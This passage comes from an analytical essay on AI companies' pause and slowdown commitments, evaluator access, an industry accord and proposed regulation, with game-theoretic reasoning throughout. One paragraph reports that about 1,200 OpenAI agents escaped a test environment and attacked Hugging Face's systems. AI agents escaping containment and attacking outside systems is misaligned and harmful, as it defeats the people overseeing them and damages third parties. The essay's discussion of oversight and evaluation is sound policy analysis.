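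The pledge had some influence. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, although a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by pausing. Anthropic found it harder than it had expected to recognise when the trigger for a pause had been met. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies had ended. Critics of MAIM expect states to have the same trouble recognising when a rival has crossed a red line.

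As far as is known, these promises had never required OpenAI or Anthropic to stop work before the companies withdrew them. Withdrawing a promise early does a company less harm than breaking it later, and a rival that foresees an early withdrawal will trust the promise little from the start.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes its strongest commitments conditional on what competitors do. These commitments cover AI that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will match their efforts, and delay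 if necessary.

The policy contains no firm promise for the case in which competitors are close behind and less careful. If leading developers are only a few months apart, that case may well be the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case too, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Outside reviewers check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Its board can change the policy, though it has to publish the change.

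In June 2026 Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A believable offer of this kind could lead B to pause. If B knows that A will pause only after B has, B gets 4 by pausing and 2 by racing. But once B has paused, A would get 5 by racing and 4 by pausing, and a company that only "expects" to pause has not bound itself. Anthropic also wanted several developers in several countries to take part. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is only 59%.

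### Letting evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, but not to stop training them. He proposed coordination first among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law was an obstacle, and then with authoritarian states. Anthropic would take one step alone by giving outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

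Outside evaluators provide the detection that a pause would need, and a company can admit them first without falling behind, though doing so does not commit it to pause. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

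Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks evaluators' access still falls short of what the companies promised. Coe and Vaynman found that a similar fear of exposing secrets hinders arms inspections between states.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as well, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* incorrectly describes this as Anthropic paying its evaluator $1 billion. Still, Accenture will have a large investment to protect, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund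 independent evaluation.

Detection changes a company's choice only if exposure harms the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that some of this harm comes from competition for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some candidates praise such practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if Amodei is right, a company may care less about losing a few recruits than about gaining a lead in the market.

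### Pausing alone

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and work on its Astra model, and slowed other development.

OpenAI did not need its rivals to pause too. If a company expects racing to cause it an extra loss of 3, for instance through another escape, it does better to pause regardless of what its rivals do, just as it would under a fine of 3. Such a pause lasts only as long as the company fears the loss, and a rival that thinks its own systems are safe has no reason to join.

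On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment with human intentions. He called the six weeks "very substantial", and they would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may extend the delay, and it is continuing smaller research projects.

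In Fearon's terms, the delay is a sunk cost. It suggests that Anthropic will give up something for safety, unless it needed the time anyway, but it does not bind the company to delay again. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before Amodei's announcement. This shows that Anthropic was not waiting for its rivals to stop, though it is not evidence of how Google would respond to a rival's pause.

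### Asking for a law

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside evaluator test the controls, and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also does not specify when a company would have to stop. The signatories left open the possibility of making its measures law.

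In his November essay, Amodei asks for such a law. It would let the authorities block the training or release of unsafe models, and would bar companies from using a much stronger new model to improve its successor for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait starts when training ends, a date evaluators can check more easily than whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If companies normally needed six months per generation and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation by about 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half.

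Regulation can also keep competitors out. If complying with a law costs every company the same amount, a company that earns ten times that amount will hardly notice, but a newcomer that expects to earn half of it will stay away. According to The American Conservative, Amodei's plan would create a cartel of established companies. But his proposals cover only developers at or near the frontier, which spares most newcomers until they become serious competitors. Other critics want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

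Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. An American law could use fines to hold American companies to a pause, but it could not fine Chinese ones. If American developers lost the full 90 days on each generation of models and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month American lead would be gone after two generations. Amodei would combine the law with export controls on chips, hoping that China would slow down too.
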